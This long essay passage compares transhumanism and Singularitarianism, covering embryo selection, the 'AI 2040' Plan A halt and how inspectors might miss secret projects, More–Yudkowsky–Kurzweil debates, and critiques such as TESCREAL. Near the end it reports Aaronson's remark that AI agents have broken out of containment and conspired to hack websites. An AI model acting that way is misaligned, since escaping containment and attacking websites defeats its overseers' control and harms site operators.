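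One objection is that many clever people would work on AI anyway. In reply, tsvibt argues that a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a very hard problem, and that solving it may also take more intelligence. He could give that reply to almost any objection, so it isn't very reassuring. A halt to AI development is a better answer, because enhanced people would have fewer dangerous projects to join.

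### What enhancement can do so far

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a post on LessWrong, proposes creating many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average, which no existing method comes close to achieving. On the usual IQ scale, that is a score of 205. Only about one person in a trillion is that far above average, so probably nobody alive is.

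Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. A clinic tests several embryos from the same couple, and the parents implant the one with the best predicted score. By 2025 some Americans were paying up to $50,000 for tests that included a prediction of intelligence. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points. The predictions have improved since then, but each additional embryo helps less than the one before. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it, so testing ten times as many embryos would raise the gain from 2.5 points to only about 4.

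Gene editing could in theory do much more, because it can combine useful variants that no single embryo inherited. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing therapy made only for him, which corrected one wrong letter of DNA in his liver. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects, and scientists still do not know exactly which ones matter. They would also need to make many edits without causing damage, and then turn an edited cell into a healthy embryo. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, so the law is still an obstacle, as it was in 1999.

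Editing adults would be faster than enhancing embryos, because nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. But an edit has to reach a large share of the brain's cells, and many of the relevant genes may act mostly before birth. One of the two people who made a widely read 2023 proposal for editing adult brains said in 2026 that it had been far too optimistic. He still thought enhancing embryos was quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

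Brain implants are further along as medicine than as enhancement. By early 2026, about twenty people had received implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The implants let people with paralysis control a computer by thought, but most other people can already control one faster with their hands. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that screens already deliver information to the brain very well. An implant that delivered skills or understanding would have to write in the brain's format, which scientists are far from decoding.

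They reject the hope that implants could let people keep up with AI. Trying this would be like trying in 1908 to build a cyborg horse that could compete with the Model T. *We have to Upgrade*, a LessWrong post, takes the other side. It predicted that people would lose control of AI in about six years and called for much more work on brain interfaces in the meantime. Six years is very little time for brain interfaces to go from moving a cursor to greatly increasing intelligence, and a company that managed it might use the same discoveries to improve its AI.

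The methods that might work soonest have small effects. Stronger ones need more research, and then the enhanced children have to grow up. Suppose a clinic learned to produce greatly enhanced embryos by 2030, which is very optimistic. The first of those children would turn 25 in about 2056, and might then need decades to solve alignment.

### Could a halt last that long?

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues recommend a "Plan A" under which the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than within the next few years. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, calls it a wish list, not a prediction. Kokotajlo admitted to Axios, in *First look*, that its audience was "probably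 not going to listen".

The plan does not stop AI altogether. Companies would have to publish everything about their research except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and inspectors would monitor the big computer clusters. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The decade would go to solving alignment and sharing power widely, without relying on enhanced people. When a reader asked about brain implants, one of the plan's creators said he would probably have written a different scenario if he expected the implants to raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations.

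Plan A would delay superintelligence much longer than the roughly one-year pause in Bostrom's detailed model, but not long enough to enhance a generation, because a child born in 2028 would be only 12 in 2040. Kokotajlo's group also describes a long shutdown, "Plan S", which some readers preferred because it might gain 25 years or more.

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce even the shorter delay, because inspectors who count chips cannot track new ideas. One commenter on *AI 2040* thought that researchers would probably find a much more efficient way for machines to learn, and that the plan did nothing to prevent this. If a superintelligence could then run on modest hardware, monitoring the big clusters would no longer be enough. Another reader replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. Even if so, the remaining 10 per cent could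 add up to a great deal over 25 years.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of Kokotajlo's team argues that a secret project would struggle to stay hidden and would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the plan would make cheating visible and costly. But inspectors still have to decide whether a strange reading is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret programme, and they can misjudge it or come under pressure to ignore it.

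One reader proposed a complete shutdown that would destroy the most advanced chip factories and the machines that supply them. A member of Kokotajlo's team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a secret project would matter more if everyone else had stopped. After a shutdown, a secret project with 100,000 old chips and ten years of progress could be far ahead of the rest of the world, whereas under Plan A it would have to catch up with powerful AI systems developed legally.

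Even if the halt is fairly stable, it is much less likely to last 25 years than ten. If it has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 47 per cent chance of lasting 25. At 5 per cent a year, those chances fall to 60 and 28 per cent.

If a halt collapsed after fifteen years, ordinary safety researchers would still have had fifteen years to work, but enhanced children would have contributed almost nothing because the oldest would still be at school. A plan that depends on enhanced children therefore needs a much more durable agreement than one that depends on adults who already work on alignment. An enhancement method that worked on adults would be far more useful in a short halt, but at present it looks harder to develop than one for embryos.

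If enhancement research starts only after a halt in AI development begins, it can't make up the lost years. Anyone who wants it to help with alignment therefore has to fund it now, without knowing whether governments will ever agree to a halt.

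## Where do the two movements disagree?

Besides disagreeing about whether to enhance people before building a superintelligence, transhumanists and Singularitarians have disagreed about more basic things: whether people can choose their futures separately, whether humanity has to survive, how suddenly the change will come, and who should control it.

### One person's choice or everyone's fate

Transhumanists usually treat enhancement as a personal decision. Many call this "morphological freedom", the right to change your own body or leave it as it is. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More still defends it. In a written debate, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More says that people may be at different stages of becoming posthuman at the same time. A woman might live to 200 with rejuvenated organs while her neighbour chooses to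 grow old, and neither would need the other's permission.

In his Principle of Globalism, Yudkowsky instead expected that whatever a superintelligence did would happen to everyone, so nobody could have a private Singularity or stay out of everyone else's. A Singularitarian had to be willing to share the fate of the majority, whatever they thought it would be. He used the term "posthumanist" for a woman who hoped to upload first and leave the rest of humanity behind.

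Yudkowsky compared the rule against wanting a private Singularity to the meaning of "libertarian". Someone who wants liberty only for himself might as easily support a dictatorship, whereas a libertarian wants liberty for everyone, though his reasons may be entirely selfish. Similarly, a Singularitarian could be "in it for the godhood" if she believed that everybody else could have it too, or expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity if she expected to die with the rest. She could even think that the first group to build an AI would control the universe, as long as she was willing to let another Singularitarian build it. Yudkowsky made the rule part of the definition because he feared that people who wanted a private Singularity would take over the word, and that the public would then rightly call them Nazis.

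James Hughes doubts that most Singularitarians lived up to Yudkowsky's rule. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), he writes that most of them in effect expect to be among the lucky few who merge with superintelligence while others are left behind. He cites no survey, and his main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that robots would supersede humanity and that some people might join them as uploads. But someone can predict such a future without wanting it for themselves, and the rule excluded only people who wanted it.

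The two views conflict most sharply over someone who wants nothing to do with the Singularity. Suppose a farmer refuses every implant and never uses AI. In More's view, others should respect her choice, but Yudkowsky's view is that she cannot opt out, because what happens to her farm will depend on the superintelligence's goals.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had a partial answer. A Friendly AI designed around "volition", meaning people's own wishes, might respect everyone's choices and leave the farmer alone. That would give transhumanists the freedom they want, but the farmer would owe her freedom to the AI's designers, and nobody would have asked her whether to switch the AI on.

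Other Singularity enthusiasts gave choice less weight. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should maximise "happiness, growth and choice", where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He accepted that people's choices would conflict, and he would side with whoever's choice led to more happiness and growth overall. The farmer would probably lose her land if a superintelligence had a better use for it.

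More's position also has a weakness, because his neighbours can make separate choices only if neither becomes powerful enough to control the other. If enhancement spreads gradually, laws and ordinary competition may be enough to prevent that. If one AI or upload suddenly gets far ahead of everyone else, people will keep their morphological freedom only as long as that AI or upload allows it.

### Must humanity survive?

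In 2000 Yudkowsky was willing to accept a Singularity that killed everyone. Under the Principle of Solidarity, he asked readers to suppose they knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including the Singularitarians. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it might still be a goal all of humanity could share.

He had two reasons. First, he believed that no species could continue forever with minds at the human level, because someone would eventually build either a superintelligence or a weapon that killed everyone. Second, he thought people were going to die anyway, and dying "in the creation of something better" seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He found the prospect far less attractive than Apotheosis, his name for endless growth for every human being, but he wanted people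 to face the possibility that no better outcome was available.

The idea makes more sense given Yudkowsky's early belief that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he argued that a superintelligence would drop any goals that conflicted with moral truth, as a scientist drops a false theory. But he admitted that when he first predicted ethical superintelligences, he hadn't known what "ethical" meant. For all he knew, the ultimate good might require using humanity for "spare atoms". In the Principles, he added that if we became intelligent enough to understand why, we would agree and kill ourselves.

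Yudkowsky also doubted that people could survive the Singularity as themselves. Some futurists expected to become superintelligent and still enjoy chocolate. He thought they were fooling themselves, because evolution had given them that taste for reasons that would no longer apply, and the taste would have to survive every redesign of their minds. He put the chance at 85 per cent that, in an AI humans could design, rational goals were certain to replace arbitrary ones beyond some level of intelligence. He described an "archive" in which your old personality would keep running as a backup while later versions of you became unrecognisable, but he gave it a low probability.

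Most transhumanists want to live on as themselves. Max More hopes to progress from human to something better "according to my values". Kurzweil told More that he would rather call the future "post biological" than "post human", because it could keep our better values and nothing of true value would have to be lost. Bostrom's objection that people are not disposable also applies to the Shiva-Singularity, in which everyone dies and something else takes their place.

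Cannon goes further and calls indifference to humanity's place in the future immoral. He argues that values can mean something to us only in human terms. Someone who rejects all of those terms at once has no standard left for judging anything better or worse. This is a good reply to the Shiva-Singularity, because Yudkowsky was asking people to die for "something better" but could not say how it would be better.

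The argument about chocolate also has a gap. A taste is not a belief, so a superintelligence could know every fact and still like chocolate without being wrong. By the same reasoning, it could want something worthless without being wrong. If so, humanity might die to create a mind that spent eternity on something nobody would consider good.

Yudkowsky's views moved in this direction. In 1998 he called programming arbitrary goals into an AI "incredibly dangerous". By 2001 he was working on how to make an AI benevolent, and wrote that if no objective morality existed, he would choose Apotheosis. Goertzel reports that by 2004 Yudkowsky considered it most important to preserve "humaneness". Goertzel was still closer to the earlier view. He thought a superintelligence that maximised only happiness and growth would probably not keep the human race, since humans are "far from maximally happy". He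 added choice to his principle partly for that reason.

Yudkowsky, who founded Singularitarianism, has since come to agree with the transhumanists that humanity has to survive, and human extinction is now the outcome he most wants to prevent. Torres, a philosopher, quotes Yudkowsky as writing in Time in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions is that everyone on Earth will die. Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability above 95 per cent.

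### A surge or a sudden break?

Max More has long expected superintelligence, but he doesn't expect it to transform the world overnight. He calls his version "Singularity as Surge", a historically brief period in which people pass from the human condition to a posthuman one. Progress would be very fast but continuous, and people would change in stages. He thought it fairly likely that human lifespans would increase greatly before anyone became superintelligent. On this view, someone who plans to leave life extension until after the Singularity has the order backwards.

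Max More doubted that a machine with human-level intelligence would quickly make itself far more intelligent. He argued in 1998 that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to do this to themselves. He added that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with slower people and companies.

More gave Kurzweil examples from business. Companies used computers for decades, but the effect on productivity became clear only in the mid-1990s, after they had reorganised their work. When he advised companies, he often saw projects to install good customer-management software fail because employees still had the old incentives. He expected the slower parts of society to hold back the faster ones in the same way. His best guess for the Singularity was around the middle of this century, and he thought it would come no earlier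 than 2020 and probably no later than 2100.

Yudkowsky called More's doubt about human-level machines the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that a machine with every human ability would already be well beyond human level, because it would also have the strengths of a computer. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, who would wonder where to put his queen and a blink later have checked a million moves. An AI could have a similar advantage in programming, perceiving code as directly as we perceive shapes.

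Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to stall early, while it could only tune the program it had been given. Once it understood its own design, he thought, it could invent new abilities for itself, and its intelligence would "snap" upwards and quickly pass the human level.

Yudkowsky conceded several times that More could be right, and he even improved More's argument. He noted that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence but might also mark a barrier that stops every kind of mind. He answered that evolution designed human brains, so our level may show where evolution got stuck, which tells us little about a mind that can rewrite itself. If a lack of computing power did hold an AI at human level, he thought it would break through within ten years.

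This is a reasonable answer to the idea of a universal barrier, but it does not deal with slow experiments or slow companies. Kurzweil tried to show that the disagreement was smaller than it looked. A simplified version of his mathematics starts with *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assumes that it grows in proportion to the computing power in use. If computing power is itself proportional to *W*, then in suitable units

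d*W*/d*t* = *W*,

and knowledge grows exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If spending on computers also rises in proportion to *W*, total computing power is proportional to *W*², so

d*W*/d*t* = *W*².

If *W* starts at 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. By then the exponential curve has reached only about 2.7. Kurzweil concluded that a "rather subtle difference" in assumptions separates a surge from a mathematical singularity.

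More found Kurzweil's analysis compelling but thought it might describe the invention of new technology better than its adoption. Neither equation includes the years a hospital or a company may take to change how it works. More told Kurzweil that the date mattered for practical reasons, since someone who expects another 50 years of ordinary human life should save more than someone who expects 25.

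Neither equation describes what Yudkowsky meant by the Singularity. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) recalled asking Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil said the AIs' speed was another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course. Yudkowsky, who expected faster minds to advance technology faster than Moore's Law predicts, found the answer bizarre and concluded that Kurzweil's Singularity was just "the ordinary progress of technology".

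In his reply to comments by More and others, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would produce kinds of progress that people understand less well than past advances. His version of the Singularity therefore did not require an infinity either, and it could take years.

More is still cautious. In August 2025, he published an essay called "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. A reader pointed out that American productivity rose by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent in the following 35 years. More agreed that economic growth was not speeding up and that AI had shown no sign of changing this. He added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, so slow growth in the past does not prove them wrong. For the same reason, it does not support them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the whole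 idea rests on assumptions about growth that lack sufficient support.

The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are evidence against a barrier at the human level, at least in mathematics. But AI has overtaken people in one subject after another, and is still behind in some, rather than passing them all at once as Yudkowsky expected. Drug trials, meanwhile, take about as long as they did before, as More would have predicted. Both men were partly right, and the evidence so far does not show whether a machine that can fully redesign itself would speed up everything else.

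### Markets or democratic control?

Yudkowsky traced Singularitarianism back to anarcho-capitalism and libertarian science fiction. Hughes gives transhumanism as a whole a longer and more left-wing history, starting with Francis Bacon's 1626 novel *New Atlantis*, about a society without slavery or poverty whose scientists try to prolong life and restore youth. Two of the thinkers he considers closest to modern transhumanism were Marxist scientists of the 1920s. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to choose their own genetic traits, and the Irish scientist J. D. Bernal imagined them settling space with brains linked to machines. In the 1970s the Iranian-American futurist FM-2030 wanted to automate work and replace elected politicians with direct electronic voting.

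On this account, the Extropians were latecomers. They expected the state to become irrelevant and blamed government regulation for slow progress in medicine. They were never typical of the wider movement that followed. In the World Transhumanist Association's surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. By 2007, 16 per cent of members called themselves technoprogressives.

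Hughes thinks the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it seemed to make politics unnecessary. If technology will advance whatever people do, they don't need to organise. If governments are also too slow and too stupid to manage a superintelligence, then only a small group of programmers can make it safe. He says the libertarian investor Peter Thiel was the Singularity Institute's main backer, and that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the Association's board and pushed out the left.

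Hughes was on the losing side of that dispute, so his account is partisan. Thiel was also the main funder of the Methuselah Foundation, which works on ageing, so he supported ordinary transhumanist projects too. The charge of believing in inevitable progress fits Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky. In 2002 Yudkowsky accused Kurzweil of leaving no role for individual action. He wrote that the Singularitarians were "people with a cause" and that Kurzweil was only "a man with an idea".

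The point about a small group of programmers fits the early Institute well. Its supporters had serious reasons for working that way: they thought laws would drive research underground, and a few careful people could act before any parliament understood the problem. But Yudkowsky also believed that everyone would share the result, which is a good reason to give everyone a say in the decision. Technoprogressives want public control of powerful technologies for much the same reason.

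Hughes restated the technoprogressive position at a conference in London on 19 and 20 September 2026. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) accuses Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk of promoting "technofascism". He says they see democracy as an obstacle and dream of private states run by corporations. He rejects their "market accelerationism", the belief that profit-driven technology corrects its own faults or benefits everyone automatically. He wants democratic control of new technologies, with their benefits shared by everyone as public goods.

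Hughes is almost as critical of the left. He argues that billionaires will have "an ideological monopoly over hope" if they promise limitless energy, superintelligence and very long lives while progressives offer working people only lower consumption. His alternative is a four-level programme he calls the "Technoprogressive Stack", with computing infrastructure at the bottom and individual self-determination at the top. Like More, he wants people to control their own bodies and minds, but he thinks most of them will need public institutions to do so.

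Yudkowsky has moved towards Hughes on the role of government, since he now wants states to control the AI companies. But he wants states to use that control to halt AI development, while Hughes wants them to spread the benefits of technology. Hughes also lists existential risk from AI alongside the far right, climate change and the power of the very rich, whereas Yudkowsky puts it before all of them. Yudkowsky still organises his politics around superintelligence, as he did in 2000.

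### Can you be one without the other?

In 2013 a member of LessWrong described Singularitarians as transhumanists who concentrate on the intelligence explosion, rather than on nanotechnology, life extension or cryonics, and who do something about it. By this description, a biologist who spends her career on ageing and never thinks about AI can be a transhumanist but not a Singularitarian.

Lincoln Cannon thinks the Singularity is important but rejects the label "Singularitarian" for four reasons. Some people associate the word with the belief that the Singularity will be purely good, while he thinks it could also be horrible. Some associate it with inevitability, and he thinks people should act as though their choices matter. Some associate it with indifference to human beings. He also finds the word cumbersome.

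Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the movement as it was in 2000. Yudkowsky accepted members who wanted only a particular kind of Singularity, and he insisted that it would happen because people brought it about. The complaint about indifference is fair when aimed at someone who could accept a Shiva-Singularity. But Cannon also supports developing AI and advocates "human transformation into superintelligence". If he works towards that, he meets Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian, even though he doesn't want the name.

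Singularitarians who are not transhumanists are harder to find. The LessWrong member imagined a scientist, perhaps a game theorist, who goes into AI safety to do some good and advance her career, and has no interest in living for centuries or becoming posthuman. In 2013 he thought there might be nobody like this. AI companies and governments now employ safety researchers, so someone like her could easily exist.

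Someone who hopes for a safe superintelligence and works to make one possible meets Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian, even if she isn't a transhumanist. She doesn't meet it if she wishes that nobody would ever build a superintelligence and works on safety only because companies are trying to.

Nobody knows how many AI safety researchers support Singularitarianism but not transhumanism. Almost nobody in the IEET's 2013 survey supported Singularitarianism alone, but the IEET is a transhumanist think tank and the respondents were its readers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did much to start the field of AI safety, both came from transhumanism, but the people who joined later may not have.

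Writers sometimes treat transhumanists and people who fear AI as opposing camps. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes "growing tension" between "doomers" and transhumanists after an online debate between More, Yudkowsky, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the designer Natasha Vita-More. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) dates the debate to January and describes it as a Humanity+ event. Yudkowsky argued that everyone would die if anybody built a superintelligence whose workings nobody understood. More thought that too much caution could also lead to deaths, since everyone is ageing, while Sandberg thought several layers of imperfect protection might be enough.

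But Yudkowsky still wants people to enhance themselves and eventually to build a superintelligence that helps them, so this was an argument among transhumanists. A safety researcher who wants no superintelligence at all disagrees with both sides, and has no reason to leave other work until after the Singularity because she hopes it never happens.

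## Does hope in the Singularity lead people to neglect present problems?

For about twenty years, critics have accused Singularitarians of encouraging people to think they needn't work on poverty or climate change now because a superintelligence will solve both. Some enthusiasts do talk this way, and at least one prominent Singularitarian has criticized them for it, but there is much less evidence that the belief changes what people do.

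### Betting on a rescue

The futurist Jamais Cascio argued in 2007 that people should not bet their survival on a Singularity that may never come, using climate change as his example. Much of the carbon dioxide people release stays in the air for centuries, so each decade spent waiting for a superintelligence to solve the problem leaves the next generation with a bigger one.

Even a confident believer has reason to agree. Suppose that cutting emissions costs *C* and prevents damage worth *D*, and that *p* is the chance that a superintelligence will arrive in time to undo the damage anyway. Cutting emissions is worthwhile if

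(1 − *p*) × *D* > *C*.

Someone who thinks a rescue is 60 per cent likely should still act if the damage would be more than two and a half times the cost of preventing it. At 90 per cent, the damage would have to be more than ten times the cost. The case for acting is stronger because some of the damage can't be repaired, as people will die in floods and heatwaves in the meantime.

A Singularitarian can reply that a small group should work on whatever it does best. This is a good reason for an AI programmer to leave climate policy to other people, but not a reason for her to tell them to stop working on it.

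In 2010 Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's media director, lost patience with transhumanists who expected technology to solve everything. According to Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd*, he had just read an opinion piece by an especially optimistic one. Speaking for himself rather than the Institute, he advised people who took huge quantities of supplements in the hope of living forever to get some exercise, such as a run or a hike, and to sign up for cryonics if they wanted to.

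Anissimov thought it unrealistic to rely on technology for everything until nanotechnology could work on the body molecule by molecule. He might not have objected once that nanotechnology existed. Cascio's objection is broader, because it applies to anyone who isn't sure the technology will ever exist.

### The rapture for nerds

In a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, John Horgan called the Singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He repeated the joke that it is "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase from a 1998 novel by the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. In popular American evangelical belief, the Rapture is the moment when Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. Horgan wanted scientists and engineers to help with problems such as poverty, famine and climate change instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific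 fantasies".

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner made a closer comparison in 2012, between Kurzweil's predictions and those of evangelical writers such as Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller suggested that the end would come within a generation of Israel's founding in 1948. Both men told readers that many of them could live to see a complete transformation of human life. Lindsey's deadline has passed, and so has the window from 2005 to 2025 that Yudkowsky once gave for the Singularity.

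Kurzweil had already answered this kind of criticism in *The Singularity Is Near*. He admitted apparent similarities with religion but said he had not been looking for a substitute for faith. He had started tracking technology trends to time his inventions, since a product has to suit the world that exists when it is finished.

This is a fair reply to the charge that he relies on faith, because data can prove him wrong. In 2008 he predicted from past growth that solar power would meet all the world's energy needs within about 20 years. Solar panels supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Solar power has grown very quickly, but his prediction will almost certainly prove wrong. But his reply does not answer the charge of neglect, because a forecast from good data can make people as passive as a prophecy can,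 especially if it predicts that progress will follow a smooth curve whatever they do.

Yudkowsky's kind of Singularitarian has a better answer to the charge of neglecting present problems. In his view, the Singularity, unlike the Rapture, will happen only if people bring it about, and it could go badly even for those who believed in it. He is therefore calling people to act, not promising them rescue. But this answer applies only to the activists, who were always far fewer than Kurzweil's readers. Activists, like missionaries, can also neglect every problem outside their cause.

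Readers of Amor Mundi, the blog of the critic Dale Carrico, argued about this at length in 2007. A commenter called "Utilitarian" accepted that Singularitarians and religious believers had some motives in common. But Utilitarian said that people who take antibiotics and people who take homeopathic remedies also have similar motives, and that environmentalism or socialism could be compared to a religion in the same way, so you have to examine the claims themselves.

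Another commenter replied that nobody inside the movement was examining them impartially. The commenter recalled that a member of the SL4 list had written in 2004, apparently in earnest, that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and that nobody on the list had seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of such an accident was close to zero, but denied that the movement was a cult, because it had no single guru and its best-known thinkers criticised one another.

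The critic also quoted Bertrand Russell, who defined fanaticism as thinking one matter so important that it outweighs everything else. Russell advised acting only on what is probably true when being wrong would be disastrous. Utilitarian objected that this rule would also exclude most political action and donations to cancer research, because the chance that one person's effort changes the outcome is usually much nearer to 0.00001 than to 0.51.

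That objection leaves out part of Russell's point. He was thinking of people who burned heretics and did terrible harm if their theology was wrong. A donor who backs the wrong cancer project only wastes her money. Someone who gives up other good work for a Singularity that never comes is much more like the donor, unless she persuades a government or a whole profession to do the same.

Utilitarian also noticed that Carrico left more questions to future generations than the Singularitarians did. Carrico wanted to solve immediate problems and gave much less weight to threats to human survival. Both sides postponed some problems, but they disagreed about which ones could safely wait.

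The religious comparison is now common. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the Catholic magazine Crisis, describes the beliefs of many AI leaders as a new religion and an "ape of Catholicism". Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, came to a similar view after hearing Elon Musk predict that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn at first took this seriously as an economic forecast, then decided that Musk, whom he sees as a salesman, was really describing a paradise. The prediction can be both, and the forecast can be checked in 2036.

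### Scott Aaronson's reasons for working on something else

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) thought the Singularity was too far off to excuse anyone from dealing with war, poverty, disease and climate change. He was an unusually sympathetic critic. He expected to hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that would end loneliness, disease and death. He also agreed with Kurzweil that suffering is bad, that there is nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology, and that machines that argued for their rights with originality and wit should have them.

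Aaronson's main reason came from his own field. Computer scientists would love to know whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Aaronson did not spend his life on that question, because somebody would have to answer much easier ones first, and nobody could answer those either. He thought the same was true of building a human-level AI or stopping death. So he put off the Singularity until people had done the groundwork, rather than putting off other work until after the Singularity.

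He also thought that a very distant goal may turn out to be the wrong one. People who get close to uploading their brains might discover that it was a foolish idea from the start. He was happy for a few people to devote their lives to the Singularity, just as a few should perhaps worry about asteroids, because that left everyone else freer to do other things. A reader, Mitchell Porter, agreed that people should divide up the work, but added that humanity could not wait until everyone was well off before turning to the challenges of advanced technology.

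Another of Aaronson's reasons was the Doomsday Argument. If civilisations everywhere grow exponentially until they use up their planets and die, most of the people who ever live will live near the end, when populations are largest. We should therefore not be surprised to find ourselves there. Aaronson used the argument as a check on the assumption that billions of glorious years lie ahead, not as proof.

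Finally, he had worked on AI as a student and thought the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he wrote, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He was not convinced that the Singularity would come by 2045 or even by 2300.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance for knowledge. If you don't know how to build an AI, the task will feel very hard, but you can infer little from that feeling about how long it will take. Yudkowsky claimed that powered flight had looked fifty years off, or impossible, both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five. The same argument counts against the dates he himself confidently gave in 2001, and by 2008 he accepted that it is very hard to predict when research breakthroughs will happen.

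Aaronson has since changed his mind about how fast AI is moving. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many sceptics said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AIs solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. He now writes that "the wild prophecies have come true", and he has no patience with people who keep asking for one more sign. He has also changed his work, spending two years from 2022 on AI safety at OpenAI, and he now has a course on the theory of AI alignment at the University of Texas at Austin.

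The comparison with P versus NP is also less convincing than it once was. AI has now proved that VP and VNP differ, a conjecture that computer scientists had regarded since the late 1970s as a "warmup" for P versus NP, as Aaronson notes. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI also released a proof about the time needed to multiply large tables of numbers. The number of steps for two *n* × *n* tables grows roughly as *n* raised to some power. The method students learn gives a power of 3, and Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. OpenAI's proof shows that the best possible power is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he never expected it to be much easier to prove that the power must exceed 2 than to prove that P and NP differ. P versus NP was still open in late November.

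So Aaronson's forecast was badly wrong, at least about research in his own field, but most of his advice has held up. Someone who bought mosquito nets in 2008 may have saved a child who is now an adult. That child could not have waited for the AI of 2026, which hasn't ended malaria anyway. His view that so few people needed to think about superintelligence now looks like the weakest part of his advice. The Singularity was one of the things most scientists were neglecting in 2008, and eighteen years of work by a larger group of safety researchers would be very useful today.

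### The TESCREAL thesis

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, make a more political version of the charge. Their acronym TESCREAL groups transhumanism and Singularitarianism with five other movements: Extropianism; cosmism, which hopes to settle and re-engineer the universe; rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing; effective altruism, which uses evidence to do as much good as possible; and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence and use visions of the far future to excuse harm to people alive today.

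Part of their evidence is that the same people belong to several of these movements. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation, Torres says the acronym began as a way to save space in a paper. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected a Singularity, helped found longtermism, and had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. The funders overlap too. Gebru says that Musk and Thiel backed the AI company DeepMind, and that Anthropic got much of its early money from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran a cryptocurrency exchange.

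They also trace the movements' ideas to eugenics, since some of the people who developed transhumanism in the early twentieth century were eugenicists. In a 2024 paper, they add that an AGI, unlike a system with one particular job, can't be properly tested for safety because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do.

The claim about present harm depends on some very large numbers. Torres cites an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the accessible universe, compared with 1.3 billion now living in poverty. Suppose an action raised the chance of that future by only one part in 10⁴⁰. It would add

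10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸

expected lives, which is hundreds of millions of times the number of people in poverty. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic can justify ignoring almost any problem that does not threaten human survival. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters of the twentieth century were "mere ripples" in the long run. Gebru gives the example of workers in Kenya who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said that the effect on his mind had cost him his family. To someone who expects utopia, she says, this is only a blip on the way.

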